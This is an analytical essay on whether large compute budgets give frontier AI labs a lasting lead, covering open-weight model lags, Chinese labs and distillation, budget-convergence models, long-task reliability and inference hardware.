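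Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the executive branch had not added any company to the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to the firms it names, and Z.ai was already on it. The Commerce Department did restrict remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese labs had been renting in other countries. Its rule, which the Select Committee on the CCP welcomes in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for access to large amounts of such computing power.

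### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day $d$ from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better:

$$\text{lag}(d) = d - \max\{\,t \le d : \text{frontier at } t \text{ not significantly better than best open model at } d\,\}$$

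The lag therefore grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then drops. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5), so judging by scores alone, the lag was at least five months when Kimi K2.6 came out.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is lower because its rule for catching up is lenient. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those re-estimates. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

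Other tests give a similar range:

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cyber capabilities, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, judging furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The October cyber figure is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI found to be the strongest open model in that field. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. Developers are unlikely to have trained for the furniture test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the lag on it is longer, so the four-month figure may be too low.

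Developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks, and the models do worse on private ones. Leading labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, so comparisons leave these out. For both reasons, the real gap between open models and those of the leading labs is larger than it looks.

A short lag can also mean a large gap in quality on a given day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached that score, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model in cyber capabilities at release, but significantly weaker than the best closed ones.

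Even so, a half-year lag is short for some purposes. The House report says that in September an American lab found Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Companies have kept releasing open models since then. Mistral, a French lab, published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A company that can tell when a coding attempt has failed could try Ergo first and send only the failed 35% to Opus. This would cost about 45% as much as using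 Opus for everything ($0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45$). Open models can take over most of the routine work this way without matching the best closed model.

Many customers already seem to want that. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most used models on OpenRouter in July were all Chinese and open-weight. However, most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

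### Chinese labs as a test of the moat

If compute decided everything, Chinese labs should be years behind. Denain and Wu's figures show how little two of them had to work with:

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Of which final training runs | about $480 million | about $27 million | about $32 million |
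| Of which experiments and the rest | about $4.5 billion | about $190 million | about $110 million |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. The gaps would be wider if all three figures covered the same months, since OpenAI's budget grew to about $8 billion in 2025. MiniMax also spent some of its money on video models, one of which probably took about 40% of the company's final training compute.

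Chinese models have nevertheless trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period has been American. A very large advantage in compute has kept American models ahead, but by months rather than years.

The small gap is hard to explain by the Chinese labs' own research, so much of what they know must have come from elsewhere. Under Tadepalli's rough model of research progress, which has an exponent of 0.45 on compute, a lab with a 23rd of its rival's research compute and equally good staff would improve its methods about a quarter as fast. On its own, it would fall another nine months behind each year. But open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, fell only about one more month behind between Epoch AI's studies of October 2025 and May 2026.

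Distillation is one of several ways it could have reached them. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. That tenfold saving is impressive, but much smaller than the thousandfold saving Grogan gets by comparing R1's reported cost with cost forecasts for American training runs.

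Kimi K2.5 allows a similar estimate. In January 2026 it scored within two points of GPT-5, which was almost six months older and had taken about 11 times as much compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, progress over those months accounts for a little over a twofold saving. The remaining factor of four or five could come from distillation, Moonshot's own skill or an error in the compute figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI marks as speculative. That remaining factor fits Ho's guess of a several-fold saving fairly well.

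*Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese hardware, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts. Ben Cottier's November report, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, puts that at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The Huawei site gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Nvidia's GB200s provide about 1,210. It cost $6.4 billion, or nearly $80,000 per H100-equivalent, at least twice the cost at a new American site. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would be slower growth than in worldwide chip sales.

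Huawei can't easily make up the difference with more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

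Chinese labs have avoided the worst of this by using Nvidia chips, many of them in rented data centres abroad, so their progress is an imperfect test of how far a lab can get on domestic hardware alone. The new Commerce rule may provide a better test.

### Building a model and serving it

A lab that catches up with a rival's model still needs enough chips to serve its own to many people. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in November 2025 that the company couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with orders. Two months later Justin Lin, who then led the development of Qwen, said that meeting existing demand took up most of his team's computing resources, leaving less for research, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to its next generation of models.

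A lab that publishes its model's weights can reach users worldwide without owning a large data centre, because anyone with spare chips can serve the model. But the companies that serve the model keep most of the revenue, which the lab needs to pay for its next one. The House report says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidised compute, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

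Open models therefore depend on their developers' willingness to release them, which can change. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for openness in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to release its next generation of models closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". According to the House report, Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

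### Who pays for the frontier?

The strongest objection to citing cheap followers as proof that compute is no moat is that followers need a leader. Sequoia observes that each advance at the frontier gives followers a better teacher, which turns an expensive search into a cheaper learning problem. If leading labs stopped funding the search, followers would soon catch up with the last good teacher and then have to do the search themselves.

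Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that losing access slows followers down. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing.

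A longer interval between releases increases a lab's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before, because the lag grows until the next release. Going from six months to 12 would add about three months to Moonshot's average. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, and a delayed lab has reason to blame somebody else. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that same month. It has only 750 billion parameters, but Z.ai says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. If that is true, being cut off has pushed the company to do more research of its own.

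Safeguards at two labs won't be enough to stop distillation. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Open-weight models can also be teachers, and because anyone can run them, a student can learn from their full output probabilities. But a developer who learns only from open models starts at least several months behind.

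A leading lab can completely protect its best model from distillation by not releasing it, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos. But it then gives up most of the revenue the model was built to earn. Most labs will probably keep selling access to models that others can learn from, and try to earn back the cost in the months before competitors copy them.

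## Will the advantage of the biggest spenders shrink over time?

The biggest spenders' advantage will probably shrink on tasks of a fixed difficulty, because better chips and methods eventually let cheap models do nearly everything that expensive ones can. But tasks can get longer or harder with no obvious limit, and the biggest spenders could keep pulling ahead on these more demanding tasks.

### A small budget against a growing one

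Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers. One always has $1,000 to train a model, which they call "meek". The other starts with $1,000 and increases its budget about 3.6-fold every year. Both train on the same kind of text, and a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) falls as a power of compute:

$$L = L_0 + a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_0 = 1.7,\quad a = 1070,\quad \alpha = 0.155$$

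No amount of compute can reduce the loss below $L_0$, because text is partly unpredictable. With this exponent, ten times as much compute removes 30% of the loss above $L_0$. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what remains, so it takes ten times as much additional compute and reduces the loss by less.

Both developers get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and methods that are 2.8 times as efficient. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the big one's 14-fold. The gap in loss after $t$ years is

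$$\Delta L(t) = a\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left(3.9^{-\alpha t} - 14^{-\alpha t}\right)$$

At first $1,000 buys about $10^{20}$ operations, which puts both models 0.85 above the floor.

| Years | Big budget as a multiple of the small one | Error above floor, small budget | Error above floor, big budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
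| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The big developer quickly uses up most of the improvement that is available, and then the small one catches up. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date of the turn. If $g_i$ is the yearly growth of the big budget and $g$ the growth that both developers share,

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln (g\,g_i)}{\ln g}\right) \approx \frac{0.52}{\alpha} \text{ years}$$

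The gap peaks after 3.3 years if the exponent is 0.155, and after about nine years (the paper rounds this to ten) if it is 0.057, an older estimate. The exponent affects only when the gap peaks, because the peak is always 24% of the starting error.

The gap starts to widen when the small budget can no longer pay for a frontier model, which for $1,000 was around 2017. If a company could afford a frontier training run in 2024 but never raised its budget, the gap would widen until 2027 with the first exponent, or until 2033 with the second.

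The small developer can fall further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. After ten years, its model is as good as the big developer's was after 5.2 years, so it is nearly five years behind, and the lag grows by about six months every year.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model a fixed budget per token can buy grows ninefold each year, until the user can afford the best model and the gap disappears. Their data give this some support. On the MMLU-Pro test, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens rapidly approached the scores of the best models at any price. Their data on training budgets are much weaker. They used parameter count as a rough proxy for budget and found that the gap had stayed the same or grown, but they call this evidence inconclusive.

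### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

The same three researchers and two others limit the original claim in a sequel. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on how one measures performance. If a measure has an upper limit, both developers approach the same limit and the gap closes. If it has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than $\log\log C$.

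That condition comes from exponential growth. When effective compute $C$ multiplies by a constant factor every year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, which is larger for the big developer. The gap in any measure proportional to $\log C$ therefore widens by the same amount each year. The gap in a measure proportional to $\log \log C$ stays constant, so a measure has to grow even more slowly than $\log \log C$ for the gap to close.

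The same ability often has one measure of each kind:

| Gap eventually closes | Gap does not close |
|---|---|
| Share of benchmark questions answered correctly | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Chance of completing a one-hour task | Length of task completed half the time |
| Chance of beating a human at chess | Playing strength on a scale with no top |

A cheap phone can already beat the world chess champion, so a person who wants a strong opponent gains nothing from a supercomputer. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point by comparing two programmers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so better models stop helping once the code is always right. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will keep benefiting from better models.

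If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest on a test, a tiny lead wins the whole contract, even when every model scores close to 100%.

### Why half a percentage point can matter

Suppose a small model gets 1% of steps wrong and a large one 0.5%. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, a model with error rate $\varepsilon$ has a $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ chance of completing $n$ steps.

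| Steps in the task | Small model succeeds | Large model succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 12 |

The ratio is roughly $e^{0.005n}$, so it grows with the length of the task. A customer who can recognise a correct result could rerun the small model until it succeeds, but on the 500-step task that would take about 150 attempts on average, compared with 12 for the large model. The small model is the better buy only if each attempt costs less than a twelfth as much as one with the large model.

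If errors fall with compute in the same way as loss, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. But halving the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% also doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that spending on compute may be worthwhile even when scores on short tests barely improve.

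The next table applies the growth rates from the convergence argument to these two models, again assuming that error rates fall like loss.

| Years | Error per step, small and large | Success on 500 steps, small and large | Steps completed half the time, small and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% and 0.5% | 0.7% and 8% | 69 and 138 |
| 3.3 | 0.5% and 0.13% | 8% and 52% | 138 and 530 |
| 6.5 | 0.25% and 0.034% | 29% and 84% | 277 and 2,000 |
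| 9.8 | 0.125% and 0.009% | 54% and 96% | 554 and 7,700 |

On the 500-step task, the gap grows from 7 percentage points to 56 and then starts to close, but the gap in task length never starts to close. Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern when they extend METR's trend in task length. They describe their results as stylised estimates, not forecasts. On their assumptions, ten years after GPT-4 a small-budget model completes 97% of one-hour tasks and a frontier model completes nearly all of them. But the small-budget model completes half of the tasks that would take a person 67 hours, while the frontier model completes half of those that would take a person about 14,000 hours.

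### Errors that breed, and errors that agents fix

Real agents' errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more new ones the models made. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

Steps can also be harder just because the task is longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small reasoning model chains of simple calculations. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model had an even bigger drop between tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

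Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. He dropped this assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows that such data can't establish that the risk falls. If some tasks are easier than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, and the risk will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

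This leaves agents' performance at high reliability very uncertain. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the longest task agents can complete 99% of the time differ 20-fold. Nobody yet knows how big the gap between cheap and expensive models is at the reliability that a lot of useful work requires.

The other assumption, that one error ruins the task, matters even more. If both models in the example caught and fixed 90% of their errors, the small model would complete 61% of the 500-step tasks and the large one 78%, so the large model's advantage would shrink from twelvefold to about 1.3-fold. If only the large model caught and fixed its errors this often, it would complete 78% of the tasks and the small one still 0.7%.

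*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. An agent has a 3% chance per step of making an error, and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. If the agent cannot fix errors, about 10% of runs reach 100 steps without an irreversible error. If it has a 25% chance per step of fixing an existing error, about 60% do.

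Agents fix some of their errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that in about two fifths of the successful runs in one sample, the agent had made an error and fixed it. But in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents failed to recover and solve the task in 69.5% of the runs where they made a mistake.

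At the moment, recovery favours the stronger models. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, restarted agents from points in their own failed runs on computer tasks, without telling them that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 24% of the time, GPT 5.5 22%, the open-weight Kimi-K3 12%, and three smaller open models less than 5%. (These rates probably understate how often agents recover, because the experiment used only runs that had failed.)

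This may be due to training more than size. Hu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on examples of recovery and then gave it Kimi-K3's failed runs. It rescued 15% of them, more than the much larger Kimi-K3 had. If recovery is that cheap to teach, it could remove much of the big spenders' advantage on long tasks. But no model in the main comparison recovered when it started 25 steps after the error, when the relevant screenshot was no longer in its context.

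### Do small developers get the same gains?

The convergence argument assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, but some of the gains stay private or help large training runs more, which could delay convergence a lot. If the small developer's methods improve 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold (half the rate on a logarithmic scale), the gap peaks at 0.34 instead of 0.20. After ten years it is still 0.21, wider than it ever gets in the original calculation. Fogelson and colleagues correctly point out that the gap still closes eventually as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether, but what happens in 20 years will matter little to a company that has to earn back its investment within a few years.

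The assumption that better chips let a fixed budget buy 1.4 times as much computing each year also has problems. In 2026 the rental price of a unit of computing seems not to have fallen. During a shortage, a small developer may gain nothing from better chips because bigger companies have already reserved them.

The big developer's budget also can't keep growing 3.6-fold a year. After 20 years it would be about $110 trillion, roughly the world's current annual output. But slower growth would close only part of the small developer's gap in loss. If the big budget stopped growing after five years, it would be 580 times smaller in year ten than in the original calculation, but the gap would still be 0.06, down from 0.09.

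A bigger weakness is that the equations cover only one way to spend money, on larger training runs with a fixed kind of text. Anthropic's final runs in 2026 were surprisingly small, and labs spend far more on experiments than on final runs. If the spending on experiments mostly produces secret methods, the size of the gap depends on how fast those methods leak, and the exponent hardly matters.

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument covers reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data. Text written by people contains a limited range of skills, so models that imitate it should end up alike. But a model that learns from practice can acquire skills that aren't in the text, and when models compete with each other, the one with more compute might keep extending its lead.

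### Will buyers settle for good enough?

Even if cheap models nearly match the best on ordinary work, the big labs will lose customers only if those customers stop caring about the difference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint that some might. It argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. But customers won't necessarily switch to a model just because it can do their work. Programmers have so far kept moving to better models, while people who want translations have not.

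Whether the biggest spenders' advantage shrinks will probably depend on the market. A company that sorts invoices has little use for a model that can work alone for a month. Companies that design drugs or defend networks may always need more capable models, because their problems get harder or their attackers get better.

### What to watch for

Open-weight models' current lag of several months behind the leaders is a poor test of the convergence argument. Open-weight developers have growing budgets and can learn from the leaders' outputs, so they aren't "meek" in the paper's sense.

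A better test would track the best model that somebody can train from scratch for a fixed sum, such as $1 million. Under the original equations, that model should fall about six months further behind the leading models each year. If it keeps pace instead, small developers are gaining more from shared progress than the argument assumes. If it falls behind much faster, the leaders are probably keeping their best methods to themselves. The comparison should use private benchmarks, because *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on those but only 4 to 6 on public ones.

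Comparing lags on short and long tasks would also help. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on longer exercises. This is what we would expect if small differences in reliability compound, though it is only one model. If the lag on long tasks shrinks to match the lag on short ones, that would be strong evidence for convergence, especially if it happens because cheap models have learned to fix their own mistakes.

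Prices would show how much buyers value having the best model. If its premium over last year's best shrinks while usage shifts to cheaper models, customers are finding the cheaper models good enough. If the premium holds or grows even as benchmark scores bunch near 100%, customers are paying for something the benchmarks don't measure.

Divergence should be clearest in task length, but task length is hard to measure. METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the other 26 would take. Its error ranges for the best models were also very wide.

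## Could inference move to other chips, smaller sites or users' own devices?

Some inference could move, mostly short chats that a small model can handle. Agents with long contexts run far better on big racks of recent chips. Those racks can be spread across several sites, but they need to be recent, so capacity bought early quickly loses value for this work.

### Turning a training site over to customers

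When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange results after every step, and one slow link delays them all. Labs therefore put training chips close together and buy very fast networks for them. Inference is easier to divide, because one rack can answer a request without contacting any other. A site built for training can also serve customers, though its owner has paid for a faster network than inference needs. A lab can't easily run a big training job on racks scattered over fifty cities.

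Training sites are often in remote places with cheap land and power, but their distance from users rarely matters for text. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a site 2,000 kilometres away adds 20 milliseconds, while a 1,000-token answer takes almost half a minute to generate at 35 tokens a second. Spoken conversation is more sensitive to delay, and some robots need a computer nearby.

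Training also involves more and more inference. In reinforcement learning the model makes huge numbers of practice attempts, and producing them is much the same work as answering customers.

However, chips may become less interchangeable. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, Google split the eighth generation of its TPU into the 8t, for large-scale pre-training, and the 8i, for inference. The 8i has more on-chip memory and a network that reduces delays. Anyone who orders a lot of one version is betting on how they will divide their compute between training and inference years later.

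### Epoch AI's index of inference performance

H100-equivalents ignore memory, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an alternative, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle, given its arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips. The unit is the capacity of one GB300.

Benchmark comparisons need a fixed workload because one system can produce very different results under different loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two tests by MLCommons, an industry body, of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin rack. The rack generated 804 tokens a second when handling five requests at a time and 48,929, about 61 times as many, when handling 1,536. At the higher load, though, each user's answer arrived at a fifth of the speed, and some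 users waited more than nine seconds for the first word.

Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Each chip in a 72-chip GB300 rack also does about 1.9 times as much as a B300 in an eight-chip server, though both use the same silicon.

Much of this comes from the number of agents that fit in memory. The table gives rough figures for Kimi K2.6, whose parameters fill 500 gigabytes, assuming each agent's cache takes 4.5 gigabytes, as it does at 128,000 tokens.

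| System | Total memory | Left after loading the model | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 4 |
| 8 B300s | 2,300 GB | 1,800 GB | 50 |
| 72 GB300s | 20,700 GB | 20,200 GB | 62 |

The model takes up most of the H100s' memory, leaving little room for customers' requests. Memory alone gives the GB300 a 16-fold advantage over the H100. Memory explains only a small part of the gap between the two newer systems, and faster links between more chips probably explain most of the rest.

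### Why agent capacity grew faster than arithmetic

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines the index with data on chip sales. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If $N_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $w_i$ the capacity of one of them, both totals have the form

$$\text{capacity} = \sum_i N_i\,w_i$$

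and differ only in the weights. Suppose the world has 100 H100s and adds 40 GB300s. Counted in arithmetic, capacity goes from 100 to $100 + 40 \times 2.5 = 200$, so it doubles. Counted in agent work, it goes from 100 to $100 + 40 \times 25 = 1{,}100$. Actual growth was much less dramatic, presumably because many of the chips in use at the start of the year were already fairly new.

Part of the gain comes from replacing a poor mix of chips with a better one, which can't continue forever. Once most working chips are about as good as a GB300, agent capacity will grow faster than arithmetic capacity only if the next generations improve memory and links just as much. The 4.6-fold figure is also specific to agents, and the two growth rates should be closer for short chats, where caches are small.

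H100-equivalents can therefore be a misleading measure of a compute moat. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A fleet of that size made up entirely of H100s could do the agent work of about 70,000 GB300s, while one made up entirely of GB300s would have about 700,000 of them. OpenAI's real mix lies somewhere in between, but two labs with equal totals could still differ severalfold in how many agents they can run.

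The usual measure, computing power, may also exaggerate how far behind China is. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 100 times Huawei's computing power in 2028 but only 11 times its high-bandwidth memory. To the extent that memory limits agents, Huawei's disadvantage in running them would be smaller than the 100-fold gap implies, though still very large.

### What old chips are worth

Nvidia reports that, on Artificial Analysis's coding-agent test, the GB300 supports 61,400 agents per megawatt and the H200, an improved H100, supports 2,600. On these figures, a site limited by power would run over 95% fewer agents with H200s than with GB300s.

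If rents were proportional to agent capacity, an H100 would rent for about 21 cents an hour, a 25th of the $5.33 average for current-generation chips. The chip needs about 1,450 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost more than half of that rent, excluding cooling.

H100s are worth more than that because they have other uses, including research and smaller models. Nexithon Technologies reproduces figures from Amazon's cloud division for chips serving models of modest size:

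| Chip | Relative output | Relative cost | Output per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L40S | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| H100 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The L40S, a fairly cheap card that nobody would choose for training a frontier model, is the best value for this kind of inference. A newer or bigger chip isn't necessarily better for it, so an old cluster can stay useful for years. But owning one doesn't keep rivals out, because they can do the same work on inexpensive cards.

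Today's best chips will age too. Dylan Patel estimates that each new generation usually does three to five times as much work per watt as the last. If Vera Rubin improves on the GB300 by that much, a large stock of GB300s will give its owner little protection against a latecomer with money and electrical power.

The site keeps its value better than the chips because a grid connection that powered H100s can also power their successors, but the owner may have to add liquid cooling and strengthen the floor.

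### Chips that Nvidia doesn't make

Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Google's share may be rising. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The new chips were also more powerful, so the computing capacity it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

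Labs already use chips other than Nvidia's on a large scale. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, notes that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has a deal for up to a million of Google's TPUs. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, points out that OpenAI ran the comparison itself, against a chip that Nvidia had already superseded.

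Other companies make chips for inference alone. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents need specialised chips because their tasks differ so much in how much arithmetic they require for each byte of memory. Cerebras, for example, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate that keeps data on the chip itself, so it writes answers very fast. But its current processor has only 44 gigabytes of this memory. Kimi K2.6 would fill more than 11 of these processors before serving any users, and each additional processor would hold the caches of fewer than ten long-context agents.

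Chips like this therefore work best alongside others. On 1 December Cerebras and Nvidia announced a system in which Nvidia's GB300s process the prompt and Cerebras chips generate the answer. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that the companies gave no benchmarks or power figures and named no customers. Nvidia had earlier absorbed much of another specialist, Groq, in a $20 billion deal. So some of the most promising alternatives to Nvidia's chips are now part of Nvidia's own systems.

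More suppliers make it harder for Nvidia to keep its prices high, but they do little to help a small lab. Designing a chip has a large fixed cost. If the design and its software cost $1 billion and each chip saves $10,000, the project breaks even at 100,000 chips, a volume only the biggest buyers need. Most of these chips also use the same scarce high-bandwidth memory. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its forecast of the world's agent capacity on memory shipments because it treats memory as the bottleneck on production. Part of the advantage therefore moves from the companies that own the most chips to those with a good design and a contract for memory. Google has both and can rent the resulting chips to Anthropic.

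### Using buildings that already exist

A full rack costs about as much per token in a small building as in a large one, so small sites are a realistic option for inference. They also save time, because power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive, according to Anton McGonnell of the chip company SambaNova, quoted in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026). Many telephone companies and older data centres have spare space and power, but new Nvidia racks can draw 120 to 250 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling. SambaNova sells lighter, air-cooled racks for such places, so McGonnell has a commercial interest in describing the problem this way.

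An operator could instead install ordinary servers with eight chips each. By Epoch AI's index, each chip would do about half as much agent work as it would in a 72-chip rack, but that may be better than waiting two years.

Software and storage can make up some of the difference. WEKA, which sells storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions for eight hours on one server with eight B300s. When they added a shared pool of flash storage for old caches, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens, and the share of requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Both companies profit from that result, and a server that already stored caches well would gain less.

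The number of sites is a bigger obstacle. Matching one gigawatt takes 200 sites of 5 megawatts, each with its own lease, staff and network connection. Labs may also hesitate to keep the parameters of their best models in hundreds of buildings that someone else guards. Small sites look better suited to open-weight models, whose parameters are already public.

### Models on personal hardware

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. It warned that tuning to benchmarks might hide a longer lag. The lag may also have grown since then. A top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. That holds at most 64 billion parameters at half a byte each, leaving no room for a cache, while the leading open-weight models now have a trillion parameters or more.

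Most everyday questions don't need a model that large. *Intelligence per Watt* (November 2025), by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested more than 20 small models on a million real chat and reasoning queries. Local models could accurately answer 88.7% of the queries, though the share varied by subject. Another measure, which tracks progress over time, rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. But every query was a single question with a single answer, so the study doesn't show whether a laptop can do an agent's work.

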